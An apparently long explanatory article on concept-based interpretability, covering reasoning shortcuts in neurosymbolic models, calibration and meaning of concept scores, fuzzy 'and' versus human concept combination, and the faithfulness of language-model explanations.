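The encoder must report an empty road as empty, because no other state leads to "go". It can report each of the three stopping states as any of the three, because they all lead to "stop". The car therefore drives perfectly under 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible ways to assign meanings. One of the 27 is the intended assignment, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

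More footage of the same kind won't rule out these shortcuts, because they don't depend on a coincidence in the pictures, as the redness detector that passed for "round" did. The count of 27 is already for the case where all four states appear in training and every answer is right.

In general, M concept states that lead to the same answer multiply the number of possible assignments by M to the power of M. Marconato and colleagues also describe a version of the task in which the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight states now leads to "go" and the other seven to "stop", so 7⁷ = 823,543 assignments leave every answer correct.

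The swap doesn't matter to someone who only wants the car to stop at the right times, as Marconato and colleagues say. It matters when people use the concepts for anything else. With the swapped encoder, the car stops for a pedestrian, but the explanation given is a red light. If someone installs the same encoder in an ambulance, with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians because the encoder labels them as red lights. If software proves that "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian", the proof will actually be about red lights. The cointension test would not detect the swap, since it ignores names. Measuring concept accuracy would, but that requires the labels that the developer hoped to do without.

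### What narrows the choice

Marconato, Teso, Vergari and Passerini worked out the general theory in a 2023 paper, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, and the later introduction restates it. Let g be the true concept state, α(g) the state that the model reports, and β the rules that turn a state into an answer. The model's answers are right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g that occurs in training

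A reasoning shortcut is any α that meets this condition but misreports at least one state. How many there are depends on the rules, on which states occur in training, on what the training rewards besides right answers, and on which assignments the encoder is able to learn. In the driving example, a change to any of the last three has a definite effect:

| Change to the original set-up | Assignments left |
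|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Training never shows a pedestrian and a red light together | 36 |
| Concept labels for one stopping state | 9 |
| Concept labels for two stopping states | 3 |
| Concept labels for all three stopping states | 1 |
| The encoder must report different states differently | 6 |
| Each detector can read only its own cue | 1 |

The second row is higher because nothing then constrains the encoder's output for "both". The encoder could even label that road as empty, and the car would drive on.

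Labels fix what the encoder reports for one state at a time. If the developer labels the concepts in pictures with only a pedestrian, the encoder must report that state correctly, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 assignments. This assumes that the encoder treats all pictures of a state alike, but in practice it might fit the labelled pictures and misread others. Labelling can also take a lot of work, because in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, but the 21 in one driving benchmark have more than two million.

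Developers can force an encoder to distinguish between states by requiring the model to reconstruct its input from the concepts. An encoder that labels everything a red light would fail, because the model could not reconstruct a picture of a pedestrian from the concept "red light". The swapped encoder would still pass, because it loses no information. Reconstruction is also difficult for real street scenes, where a pedestrian is a small part of a complicated picture.

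Restricting what each detector can read is more powerful and needs no concept labels. Suppose the red-light detector receives only the part of the picture where a traffic light would be. It must stay off on an empty road, and a road with only a pedestrian gives it the same input, so it stays off there too. The car still has to stop, so the pedestrian detector must respond. The same argument works for the red light. But someone has to choose which part of the picture each detector receives, and for street scenes that means drawing boxes by hand or trusting another model to find the objects. If the developer limits each detector to a single cue without specifying which one, the detectors can swap concepts again, which leaves two possible assignments.

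### When only one meaning fits

If the intended assignment is the only one left, a model that fits the answers as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the conditions for this result. A picture must determine its concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The rules must also make a model less sure of its answer when it divides its probability between states with different answers than when it settles on one state. The usual probabilistic designs meet this last condition.

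If no two states share an answer, an encoder that can learn any assignment has only one that gives the correct answers. Four states and two actions can't meet this condition, because some states must share an action. The condition is easier to meet when one detector reads each object separately, as when a model learns two handwritten digits from their sum. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth showed in 2023 that the digits' meanings are learnable here if two copies of one digit always give a different answer from two copies of any other. Sums meet this requirement, since 3 + 3 is 6 and 4 + 4 is 8. It isn't met when the answer is only whether two binary digits differ. The pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give "no", so the detector can swap 0 and 1 and still produce correct answers.

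All this assumes that the rules are fixed and correct. Concept bottleneck models usually learn their label predictors, and the Deep Concept Reasoner learns its rules, so both the concepts and the rules can be wrong in ways that cancel out. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could score odd digits 1 and even digits 0, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair, but −1 instead of 1 on the missing pairs. Researchers call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels help less here, because a model can learn accurate concepts and still not recover the correct rules.

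### Swaps, rotations and the cost of finding them

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the problem like a sudoku. The rules constrain which name each detector can have, and the developer wants exactly one assignment of names to satisfy them. Their analysis focuses on one-to-one assignments, in which every detector gets a different name.

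In their first example, four detectors must be named 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last names must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. There are eight solutions, because the pairs {0, 3} and {1, 2} can trade places and each pair can be reversed. Such shortcuts are symmetries, meaning changes that leave every constraint satisfied, just as turning a square by 90 degrees leaves it looking the same. Two well-chosen labels are enough to pick out one solution here. Learning that the first detector is 0 leaves two solutions, and a label for either middle detector decides between them.

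One test for shortcuts is to swap names two at a time and check whether each swap breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules with only one solution always passes this test, but that a set that passes can still have more than one solution. For example, suppose a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green, and a model is given only this order. Swapping any two names breaks the order. But if the model calls green "amber", amber "red" and red "green", the order still holds even though every name is wrong. Giving the model the correct label for one colour would also settle the other two.

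They also show that, in general, deciding whether a set of rules has an unintended solution, or shortcut, is about as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding that there are no shortcuts is coNP-complete, counting them is #P-complete, and finding the smallest repair from a list of candidate labels is NP-hard. Anyone who finds a shortcut can verify it quickly, but ruling out all of them may mean searching a space that grows exponentially, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

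These are statements about the worst case, and ordinary tasks can be easier. Takemura and colleagues ran a search program on eight tasks from rsbench, a suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 for testing concept quality, and each search took about half a second or less. These are five of the results:

| Task | Detectors | Unintended assignments | One-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
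| MNIST-Half (digit sums) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digit sums) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (shapes and colours) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The search stopped at 10,000, so the true counts for the largest entries could be far higher. But for the last three tasks, the researchers used two to eight made-up examples instead of the training data, and they simplified the Kandinsky task. The full data would rule out more assignments, so the table doesn't show that thousands of shortcuts would remain with the full data.

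Their repair method finds a shortcut, picks a detector that has the wrong name in that shortcut, fixes the name by hand and searches again. Digit tasks needed one or two fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each detector, so the developer would have had to state every meaning and the rules would have contributed nothing. On a second driving task, also with 21 detectors, the researchers report that the repair did not succeed within 100 rounds. This is puzzling because each round fixes a new detector, so 21 rounds should have been enough.

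rsbench also includes a counting tool, countrss, which estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It gives close approximations with high probability, but it assumes that the encoder handles separate concepts separately, because otherwise the calculation becomes far too large.

### One labelled example per concept

Counting shortcuts shows only what a model could learn, so researchers also train models on answers alone and compare the concepts they learn with labels the models never saw. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) did this in *Right for the Right Reasons* with DeepProbLog, a well-known system that combines a neural network with probabilistic rules. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the concepts was 0.04 on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the model learns digits from the sums of a limited set of pairs, and 0.25 on Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes.

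They then gave the model one labelled picture for each concept. The encoder turns every picture into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the point for a labelled picture serves as that concept's prototype. The closer a new picture's point z lies to the prototype p_c of a concept c, the more probable that concept is:

probability of c = exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / sum of the same expression over all competing concepts

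During training, the rules push each unlabelled picture towards concepts that would give the right answer, and the push is strongest towards prototypes that are already close to the picture. If all pictures of a 7 lie near one another, one label is enough to name the whole group.

| DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts | No concept labels | Labels, ordinary encoder | Labels, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
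| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

For the middle column, the researchers first trained an ordinary encoder on the labelled pictures, adding more than 150 altered copies for the first two tasks. On Kand-Logic this did nearly as well as prototypes, so most of the gain came from having labels at all. On MNIST-EvenOdd the prototypes made a large difference. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried older remedies on that task, including labelling every 4 and every 9, but none brought DeepProbLog above 0.10 by itself. Combining those labels with a penalty that makes the model spread its predictions over all the digits reached 0.96, but took many more labels than the prototypes did.

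The results for real driving are much weaker. Even with 126 annotated pictures, F1 reached only 0.16, and it varied so much between runs that the improvement over 0.08 is uncertain. Pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes probably don't form neat groups the way handwritten digits do. The method also depends on an example of every concept. On Kand-Logic, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no example and to 0.42 when two had none. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) keeps the single labelled example but works out in advance which combinations of concepts the rules allow, so that training doesn't need more computation as the rules get more complicated.

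### A unique meaning that training misses

Even when the rules leave only one assignment, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, demonstrate this with MNIST-Half, which uses the digits 0 to 4 and originally four sums:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The first two sums fix 0 and 1. The others allow three readings of the remaining digits. Besides the intended one, the model can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the 2, and then the 3 and the 4 follow. The researchers added this sum and later two more, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, and measured how many digits each system read correctly:

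| Sums in training | Readings left | New method | NeurASP | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| With 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

The new method stores the rules in a table of numbers in which each entry stands for one specific statement, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". When a model breaks a rule, the correction goes directly to the output responsible. With the original sums, the method's accuracy was about what either shortcut would produce, since both read every 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly. With 0 + 2 included, only the intended reading satisfies all the sums, but the method still misread almost a third of the digits. Adding the two further sums raised its accuracy to 99.5%, even though they were logically redundant.

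Takemura and Inoue conclude that systems like DeepProbLog struggle to escape their initial shortcuts. Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because every reading that satisfies the original sums gets 0 and 1 right and would score around 40%. A system that scores 0.2% has failed to satisfy even those sums. The systems had only five passes over the training data, and longer training might have helped some of them.

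A model can also satisfy a rule without learning anything from it. In another experiment, the models had no labelled 6s, only the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The model trained with Semantic Loss, a method that penalises a network for breaking rules, never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so the rule's condition never applied and the model recognised none of the 6s. With the new method, the model recognised 92.3% of them, but only 42.4% in a second collection of handwritten digits. Takemura and Inoue tested only digits, so it isn't known how the method would handle street scenes.

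### Making a model uncertain where several meanings fit

If developers can't remove a shortcut, they may at least be able to make the model's concept scores reflect the resulting uncertainty. Models trained in the usual way tend to assign very high confidence even to concepts they have got wrong.

Marconato and colleagues' method, bears, trains several encoders on the same task and rewards them for learning different assignments. One encoder may label a pedestrian "pedestrian" and another may label it "red light". Both labels make the car stop, so the averaged prediction is also to stop, but the average gives each concept a probability of only 0.5. The rules do determine the concept for green lights, so the encoders agree on those and the average remains confident. Five to ten encoders were enough in practice.

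A single encoder of the usual kind has more difficulty doing this, because it treats the concepts as independent given the picture. If it assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that the car should stop is then only 0.75, although a pedestrian is standing in front of it. To be uncertain about the concepts but certain about the answer, the encoder must represent that at least one of the two is present. NeSyDM, a newer method, does this with a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. In experiments it matched or outperformed bears.

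Both methods help people decide what to label, but neither gives "pedestrian" its intended meaning. Asking for labels where the encoders disagree reduced the number of labels needed to correct the concepts. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because all the encoders may have learned the same shortcut.

### Would richer rules be enough?

Real traffic law has more than one rule, and a model that has to obey all of them, or perform several tasks with the same concepts, has much less freedom than the driving example suggests. Suppose the encoder must serve both the ordinary car and the ambulance, with no information about which one it is in. In an emergency, the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. A red light alone now leads to a different pair of actions from any other state, so the encoder must report it correctly. The 27 assignments shrink to four, which differ only in whether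 and how they confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light".

This last confusion is harmless for driving, because neither vehicle ever has to make the distinction. But the printed reason may still mention a red light that isn't there, and the next rule someone adds may depend on the distinction.

Some tasks narrow the choice more than others. Marconato and colleagues consider a model that has seen only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. If it reads each digit separately and can call it anything from 0 to 9, the number of possible readings depends on what else it must predict:

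| What the model must predict | Readings left |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

They are mistaken that, for these two examples, the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. Neither depends on the order of the digits, so the model can still swap the meanings of 4 and 5, and those of 2 and 3. The comparison settles the order. More examples would also work. If they show that two 5s sum to 10 and that a 5 and a 3 sum to 8, the sums alone are enough.

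So richer rules can remove the ambiguity completely, but if the encoder can learn any assignment, this happens only when the answers together distinguish every concept state from every other. A developer who has such answers for every picture has in effect labelled the concepts. Rules reduce the need for labels mainly when something else restricts the encoder, such as a detector that reads each digit separately. This explains why rules work so well with digits and so poorly with street scenes, where the objects are hard to separate. Extra rules that are true can also be hard to find, and for addition there are none.

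The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that no set of true sentences can determine what its words refer to. Given an interpretation that makes the sentences true, one can shuffle all the objects in the world and adjust every word's meaning to match, and every sentence keeps its truth value. If the shuffle replaces cats with cherries and mats with trees, "cat" now refers to cherries, "mat" refers to trees, and "is on" refers to the relation one object has to another when the thing the first replaced is on the thing the second replaced. Some philosophers reply that causal contact with cats ties the word to them. Putnam answered that a theory of causal contact is just more sentences to reinterpret. The car's developer has an easier problem. Putnam's shuffle changes the meaning of every word at once, but the training answers keep the meanings of "stop" and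 "go" fixed, which rules out some shuffles. The developer can also put a pedestrian in front of the camera and see which detector responds.

### Settling a particular case

Before training, a developer can write down the rules, the concept states that occur in the data and any limits on what each detector can read, then search for other assignments that fit. If the search finds none, the rules are strong enough in principle. Any it does find show where labels are needed. For the car, all 27 assignments agree about the empty road, so labelling empty roads would be wasted effort.

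The trained model still needs a test, because training may miss the only solution, and because the calculation treats all pictures of a state alike, which a real encoder may not do. The test should include states on which the surviving assignments differ. The swapped encoder reports both concepts correctly when a picture has both a pedestrian and a red light, so revealing the swap takes pictures with, for example, only a pedestrian, and someone has to check the concepts and not just whether the car stops. The test should use many pictures, in different weather and at different distances, and the developer should repeat it whenever someone gives the encoder a new set of rules.

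## Can a truth degree be read as a person's degree of agreement?

A detector can have the right meaning for "pedestrian" or "round" and still output a number that people misread. If a model prints "round: 0.7", one reader may conclude that the object is fairly round, like an egg. Another may think there is a 70% chance that it is round, and a third that seven in ten people would call it round. Barbiero and colleagues' ordinal test uses only the order of scores, so they would conclude only that the object is rounder than one that scores 0.6.

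### Four readings of one number

| Reading | What "round: 0.7" claims | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | The object is mostly but not completely round | Compare the scores with people's ratings of how round objects are |
| Probability | There is a 70% chance that the object is round | Check whether 70% of the objects with this score are round |
| Votes | 70% of people would call the object round | Ask many people for a yes or no |
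| Order | The object is rounder than objects with lower scores | Ask people which of two objects is rounder |

A truth degree is different from a probability. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a tile is round or square, 0.7 can be the probability that the tile is round, but not its degree of roundness, because the tile is completely one or the other. When people see an egg in good light, they are sure of its shape and can rate how round it is. A degree can also differ from the share of people who say yes. Hampton points out in *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic* that everyone accepts a penguin as a bird, although a robin is a more typical one. The penguin therefore gets all the votes but a lower rating than the robin as an example of a bird.

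Votes also vary over time. *Natural categories* (1978) describes an experiment in which 30 students were given 540 pairs of an item and a category, and decided in two separate sessions whether each item belonged to its category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about less clear cases such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A vote of 70% can therefore reflect people changing their answers as well as differences between people.

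Most concept-based models learn from yes-or-no labels, which fits reading their scores as probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes each score as the confidence that a concept is present. If annotators would label both a perfect circle and a slightly flattened one "round", a well-trained detector should score both close to 1. Its scores would then be good probabilities but give little information about which object is rounder.

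### Seven out of ten

Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 70% of the objects with a score of 0.7 are round. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Testers group objects with similar scores and calculate

average over groups of |share that are round − average score|

with larger groups counting for more. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to ten objects, of which six are round, and 0.2 to ten others, of which two are round. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

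A score can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If half of all objects are round, a model that gives every object 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a ball and a brick the same score. Calibration also requires a yes-or-no truth to compare scores with, and there may not be one for whether an egg is round.

The result also depends on which labels are treated as true. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) finds that the species-wide labels Koh and colleagues used agree with the labels for individual photographs only 82–84% of the time, even where the annotators were certain. A score could therefore be well calibrated against the species labels and still be a poor guide to what an individual photograph shows.

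### Asking people how sure they are

Researchers can ask people how sure they are instead of inferring it from yes-or-no labels. The original annotators of the bird photographs marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tried different numbers for "probably" when correcting a model's concepts, and the choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly. "Probably" also doesn't show which options the annotator is unsure about. An annotator may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but undecided between "dagger-like" and "pointed". Spreading that doubt over every beak shape could make the corrections much less useful.

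Collins and colleagues therefore asked 89 people to label two birds each on 28 groups of attributes, which gave 4,984 sets of answers. People chose the options they found plausible and dragged bars to show how probable each one was. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, although the many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple improved the calibration figures. On average, their probabilities were too extreme. Options with low probabilities were correct more often than people indicated, and options with high probabilities less often. The "correct" answers were averages of the original labels for each species, so some apparent errors may have been accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

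If people tend to be overconfident, a score can't match both how confident they say they are and how often they are right. A developer has to decide whether "0.9" should mean what a typical person means by "90% sure" or that nine in ten such judgements are right.

The models Collins and colleagues tested handled these human probabilities poorly. Replacing a model's score with a person's probability sometimes corrected the model's answer and sometimes made a correct answer wrong. Training on uncertain labels helped but didn't fully solve the problem. In tests with simulated uncertainty, too much of it in the training labels did harm.

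A single probability can also mix two kinds of uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) discusses a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give "good service" a score of 0.6 because its training data contained few such phrases, or because the sentence is ambivalent and people would disagree about it. More training data would reduce only the first kind of uncertainty.

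Their system makes five predictions for each concept and reports the range, for example 0.6 to 0.8. A wide range is a sign that the system has had little training on similar cases. A separate output learns to predict how often annotators answer "unknown". On restaurant reviews, this output had a correlation of 0.785 with the actual share of "unknown" answers, compared with 0.298 for the uncertainty of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Without the separate output, their system's correlation fell to 0.356.

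This suggests that an ordinary score is a poor guide to how people would answer, but an "unknown" label doesn't necessarily mean that people disagreed. About three quarters of the labels for noise were "unknown", presumably because few reviews mention noise, and people can all agree that a review doesn't mention it. On texts labelled with emotions, the system's correlation with annotators' disagreement was at most 0.198.

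Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure uncertainty in labels from language models instead of people. Their method treats less reliable labels differently in training, but it isn't designed to show how people's opinions would divide.

### Three versions of "and"

The choice of reading matters more once a rule combines scores. Fuzzy logic replaces "and" with an operation called a t-norm, and the Deep Concept Reasoner of Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues uses one. The order of the two scores doesn't affect a t-norm's result, raising either score never lowers the result, and combining a score with 1 leaves that score unchanged. The result therefore can't be higher than either score, because reducing the other score from 1 can't raise the result.

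Three common t-norms are the product, the minimum and one named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Suppose object A is round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, while object B has 0.5 for both:

| Version | Formula for "a and b" | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.2 | 0 |

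The product and Łukasiewicz versions rank A as the better example of something round and small, while the minimum ranks B higher. The scores and the printed rule are the same in each case, so a reader can't tell from them which object the model will rank higher.

If the scores are votes, developers can find out which version of "and" is right by counting the people who said both "round" and "small". Suppose 100 people look at object A, and 90 call it round and 30 call it small. Between 20 and 30 of them must have said both. If 50 call object B round and 50 call it small, between 0 and 50 may have said both. The Łukasiewicz version gives the smallest possible overlap, the minimum gives the largest, and the product gives the overlap to expect if the two judgements are unrelated. The same holds if the scores are probabilities. If the scores are degrees, developers have no votes to count, and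 the best evidence is how people rate A and B as examples of "round and small".

### Same order, different winner

Suppose a developer changes the scale for "round", so that A's score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and B's from 0.5 to 0.4. The scores for "small" stay the same. A is still rounder than B, so the ordinal test gives the same result for the old and new scores. But the product becomes 0.18 for A and 0.20 for B, which makes B the better example.

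This happens because the product depends on ratios. On the original scale, A's score for "round" was 1.8 times B's, and B's score for "small" was about 1.67 times A's, so A had the higher product. On the new scale, A's score for "round" is only 1.5 times B's. The Łukasiewicz version depends on sums, and both objects get zero with the new scores.

B still has the higher minimum, but a change of scale can reverse that too. If A keeps its 0.9 for "round" and B drops from 0.5 to 0.2, their order on "round" is unchanged, but A now has the higher minimum, 0.3 against 0.2. The ranking by minimum is sure to stay the same only if the developer rescales every concept in the same way.

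Barbiero and colleagues treat the size of a change in a score as a convention, which is defensible when people only compare objects on one concept. But they also multiply scores in their example, and there the sizes affect the result. Agreeing on the order of objects is therefore not enough once scores are used in a rule.

A developer also wants "and" to mean the same to the model and the user, so they could apply the ordinal test to the whole phrase "round and small". If people consider A a better example of something round and small than B, the model must score A higher for the phrase. If the model computes "and" by multiplying the scores, the original scores pass this test and the rescaled ones fail, although both pass for "round" alone.

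### How people combine concepts

Psychologists have long disputed whether people's judgements follow any of these formulas. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that fuzzy logic gives some combined concepts the wrong meaning. A striped apple is a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple. No t-norm can reproduce this, because t-norms never score an object higher as a "striped apple" than as an "apple".

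Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, replies that Osherson and Smith wrongly assumed that fuzzy logic must equate belonging to a category with being close to its typical examples. An ostrich is an atypical bird but fully a bird. In the same way, a striped apple can score 1 for "apple", so it doesn't need to score higher for "striped apple". Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, instead attribute many of the problems to fuzzy set theory itself.

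Douven's reply is more convincing if researchers can measure belonging separately from typicality, and he describes a way to do it. Suppose people consider 2 cm and 4 cm typical sizes for small fruit, and 10 cm and 12 cm typical for large fruit. Each pairing of a typical small size with a typical large size gives a boundary halfway between them, so the four pairings give boundaries at 6, 7, 7 and 8 cm. A fruit of 6.5 cm is on the small side of three of the four boundaries, so it is small to degree 0.75. A fruit of 5 cm is on the small side of all four, so it is small to degree 1, although 5 cm is not a typical size.

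Researchers tested this definition on shades between blue and green and on 49 container shapes, some like bowls and some like vases. They calculated degrees from people's judgments of which examples were typical, and these closely matched the degrees that people gave directly. This is good evidence that people's ratings of degree are not arbitrary, because the two sets of degrees came from separate tasks. But the tests covered only colours and simple shapes, and only single concepts.

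To study combinations, Hampton asked people whether activities such as chess, archery and sky-diving were sports, whether they were games, and whether they were "sports that are games". They answered on a scale from −3 (clearly not) to +3 (clearly yes). Across three experiments with this and similar pairs, a formula using the average ratings for the two separate categories predicted the ratings for the combination with a correlation of about 0.97.

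The formula was none of the usual versions of "and". It was based on the product, but rescaled so that a borderline case of both concepts was also a borderline case of the combination. Hampton suggests the geometric mean as the best approximation:

√(a × b)

This gives about 0.52 for object A and 0.5 for object B. It always ranks objects in the same order as the product, but the result lies between the two scores instead of below them. Suppose a model answers "apple" when the result is above 0.5. The product for object A is 0.27, so the model does not answer "apple". A reader who combines the scores as Hampton's participants did would get 0.52 and expect the answer "apple".

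The geometric mean allows a high score on one concept to make up for a low score on the other. It also explains why people sometimes accept an item as a member of a combination more readily than as a member of one of its parts. But it can't explain all of Hampton's results:

| Item | One category | Other category | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree house | dwelling: 74% | not a building: 20% | dwelling that is not a building: 100% |
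| Refrigerator | house furnishing: 90% | furniture: 70% | house furnishing or furniture: 58% |
| Mushroom | fruit: 0% | vegetable: 50% | fruit or vegetable: 90% |

Different groups judged the parts and the combinations, so it's possible that no one contradicted themselves. But the percentages are shares of people who said yes, so Douven's distinction between typicality and belonging doesn't explain them. No average of the parts explains them either, because 100% is higher than both 74% and 20%. The shares for "or" also fall outside the range of their parts, with the refrigerator's below both and the mushroom's above both.

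In another experiment, people judged figures shaped halfway between an A and an H. Even when the figures were all clearly red, how typical their red was could affect whether people accepted them as a "red H". All these figures would get the same share of votes for "red" and the same share for "H", so a formula that uses only those shares can't predict the difference.

Hampton concludes that no single formula will work, because the result depends on which concepts are combined. People merge the typical properties of both concepts, drop those that conflict and add others from general knowledge. A typical pet is cuddly and a typical fish lives in a river or the sea, but a typical pet fish is neither cuddly nor wild. A guppy therefore fits "pet fish" better than it fits "pet" or "fish".

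These findings may not fully apply to a model's printed rules. Someone who reads "round (0.9) and small (0.3)" sees two separate numbers and may combine them more deliberately than someone deciding whether chess is a sport that is also a game. But the findings show that a developer can't assume readers will expect the product or the minimum just because logicians use them.

### Curves that pass every check

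Researchers who build fuzzy classifiers require the curves behind words such as "small", "medium" and "large" to come in the right order. They also check the curves for coverage and distinguishability. Coverage means that every possible measurement fits at least one word reasonably well. Alonso and colleagues describe a minimum degree of fit, while Gacto and colleagues require only that the degree be above zero. Distinguishability means that the curves are far enough apart for the words to have clearly different meanings.

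These two requirements conflict, because curves wide enough to cover every size overlap a lot, which makes them harder to tell apart. Developers usually compromise by making neighbouring curves cross at 0.5. Gacto and colleagues also list complementarity, meaning that the degrees for all the words should add up to about 1. Alonso and colleagues add that there should be few enough words to remember, usually three to five. They also say that special values, such as the ends of the range or the freezing point of water, should be perfect examples of the appropriate word.

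A set of curves can meet all these requirements and still not match what people mean. Suppose fruit range from 0 to 30 cm, and every curve is made of straight lines. "Small" has its peak at 0 cm and "large" at 30 cm. One developer puts the peak of "medium" at 15 cm and another puts it at 5 cm. In both versions, each curve falls to zero at the neighbouring peak:

| Peak of "medium" | 5 cm plum, "small" | 5 cm plum, "medium" | 5 cm plum, "large" |
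|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 cm | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions cover every size, cross at 0.5, keep the words in order and add up to 1, but the plum is mostly small in one and fully medium in the other. The checks can't show which version is right because they compare the curves with one another and not with how people use the words.

Gacto and colleagues describe relative measures that could help, because they compare a classifier's curves with curves from the user. One measure is based on how far the curves have moved, how much their shapes have changed and how much area they still share. But when no user's curves are available, researchers may use earlier curves that an algorithm produced. Agreement with those shows only that later training preserved them.

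The checks are also harder to apply to photographs. "Small" depends on a length in centimetres, so a developer can test every length in the range. A neural network's score for "round" depends on thousands of pixels, so there is no single scale to search for gaps. The checks also cover only individual words, so they don't help a developer choose between the product and the minimum. How rules combine words is a matter for the cointension test.

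### Finding out what one model's numbers mean

A developer who prints "round: 0.7" should decide what the number is meant to measure, then test the model on objects for which the possible readings differ. These could include eggs in good light, blurred photographs of circles and squares, and objects that people find hard to classify. One group of people would say whether each object is round, another would rate how round it is, and a third would compare pairs. The researchers would know the true shapes in the blurred photographs, so they could use them to check calibration. If the score for an egg matched people's ratings but not the share who called it round, that would favour reading the score as a degree of roundness rather than a share of votes.

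The test should also cover "and". It can follow Douven's approach to combined concepts, which is to measure the degrees for the single concepts, calculate what each version of "and" predicts for the combination, and compare the predictions with people's ratings of the whole phrase. The objects should include pairs like A and B, because the versions of "and" give similar results for an object that is clearly round and clearly small.

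If the scores rank objects correctly but are the wrong size, the developer can fit a curve that converts them to people's ratings or to probabilities, and check the curve on new objects. The label predictor would also have to use the converted scores, or the screen would show numbers the model didn't use. Changing the scale can change which object the model picks, so the developer would need to test the answers again. A simpler solution is to show only how an object ranks, such as "rounder than 80% of the fruit in the test set".

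People sometimes rate a phrase higher than both of its parts, as with the tree house. No t-norm or average can reproduce that, however good the individual scores are. In such cases, the developer could collect labels for the phrase itself and train the model to recognise it as a separate concept.

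## Does a fluent explanation describe the computation behind the answer?

A concept bottleneck model at least uses the concept scores it reports to predict the label. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it writes new sentences, and nothing in its design ensures that they describe the computation that produced the answer. They may still be accurate, but the fact that they make sense is evidence only that they are plausible, not that they are faithful to that computation.

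A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything written so far becomes input for the next token. An explanation written after the answer therefore can't have influenced it, and at best describes how the model reached it. Reasoning written before the answer, called chain-of-thought, can influence it, but the model may also reach the answer without using that reasoning.

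### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Claude's internal activity using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and followed how the features affected one another. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated that the answer was near 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another group found that the last digit was 5, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

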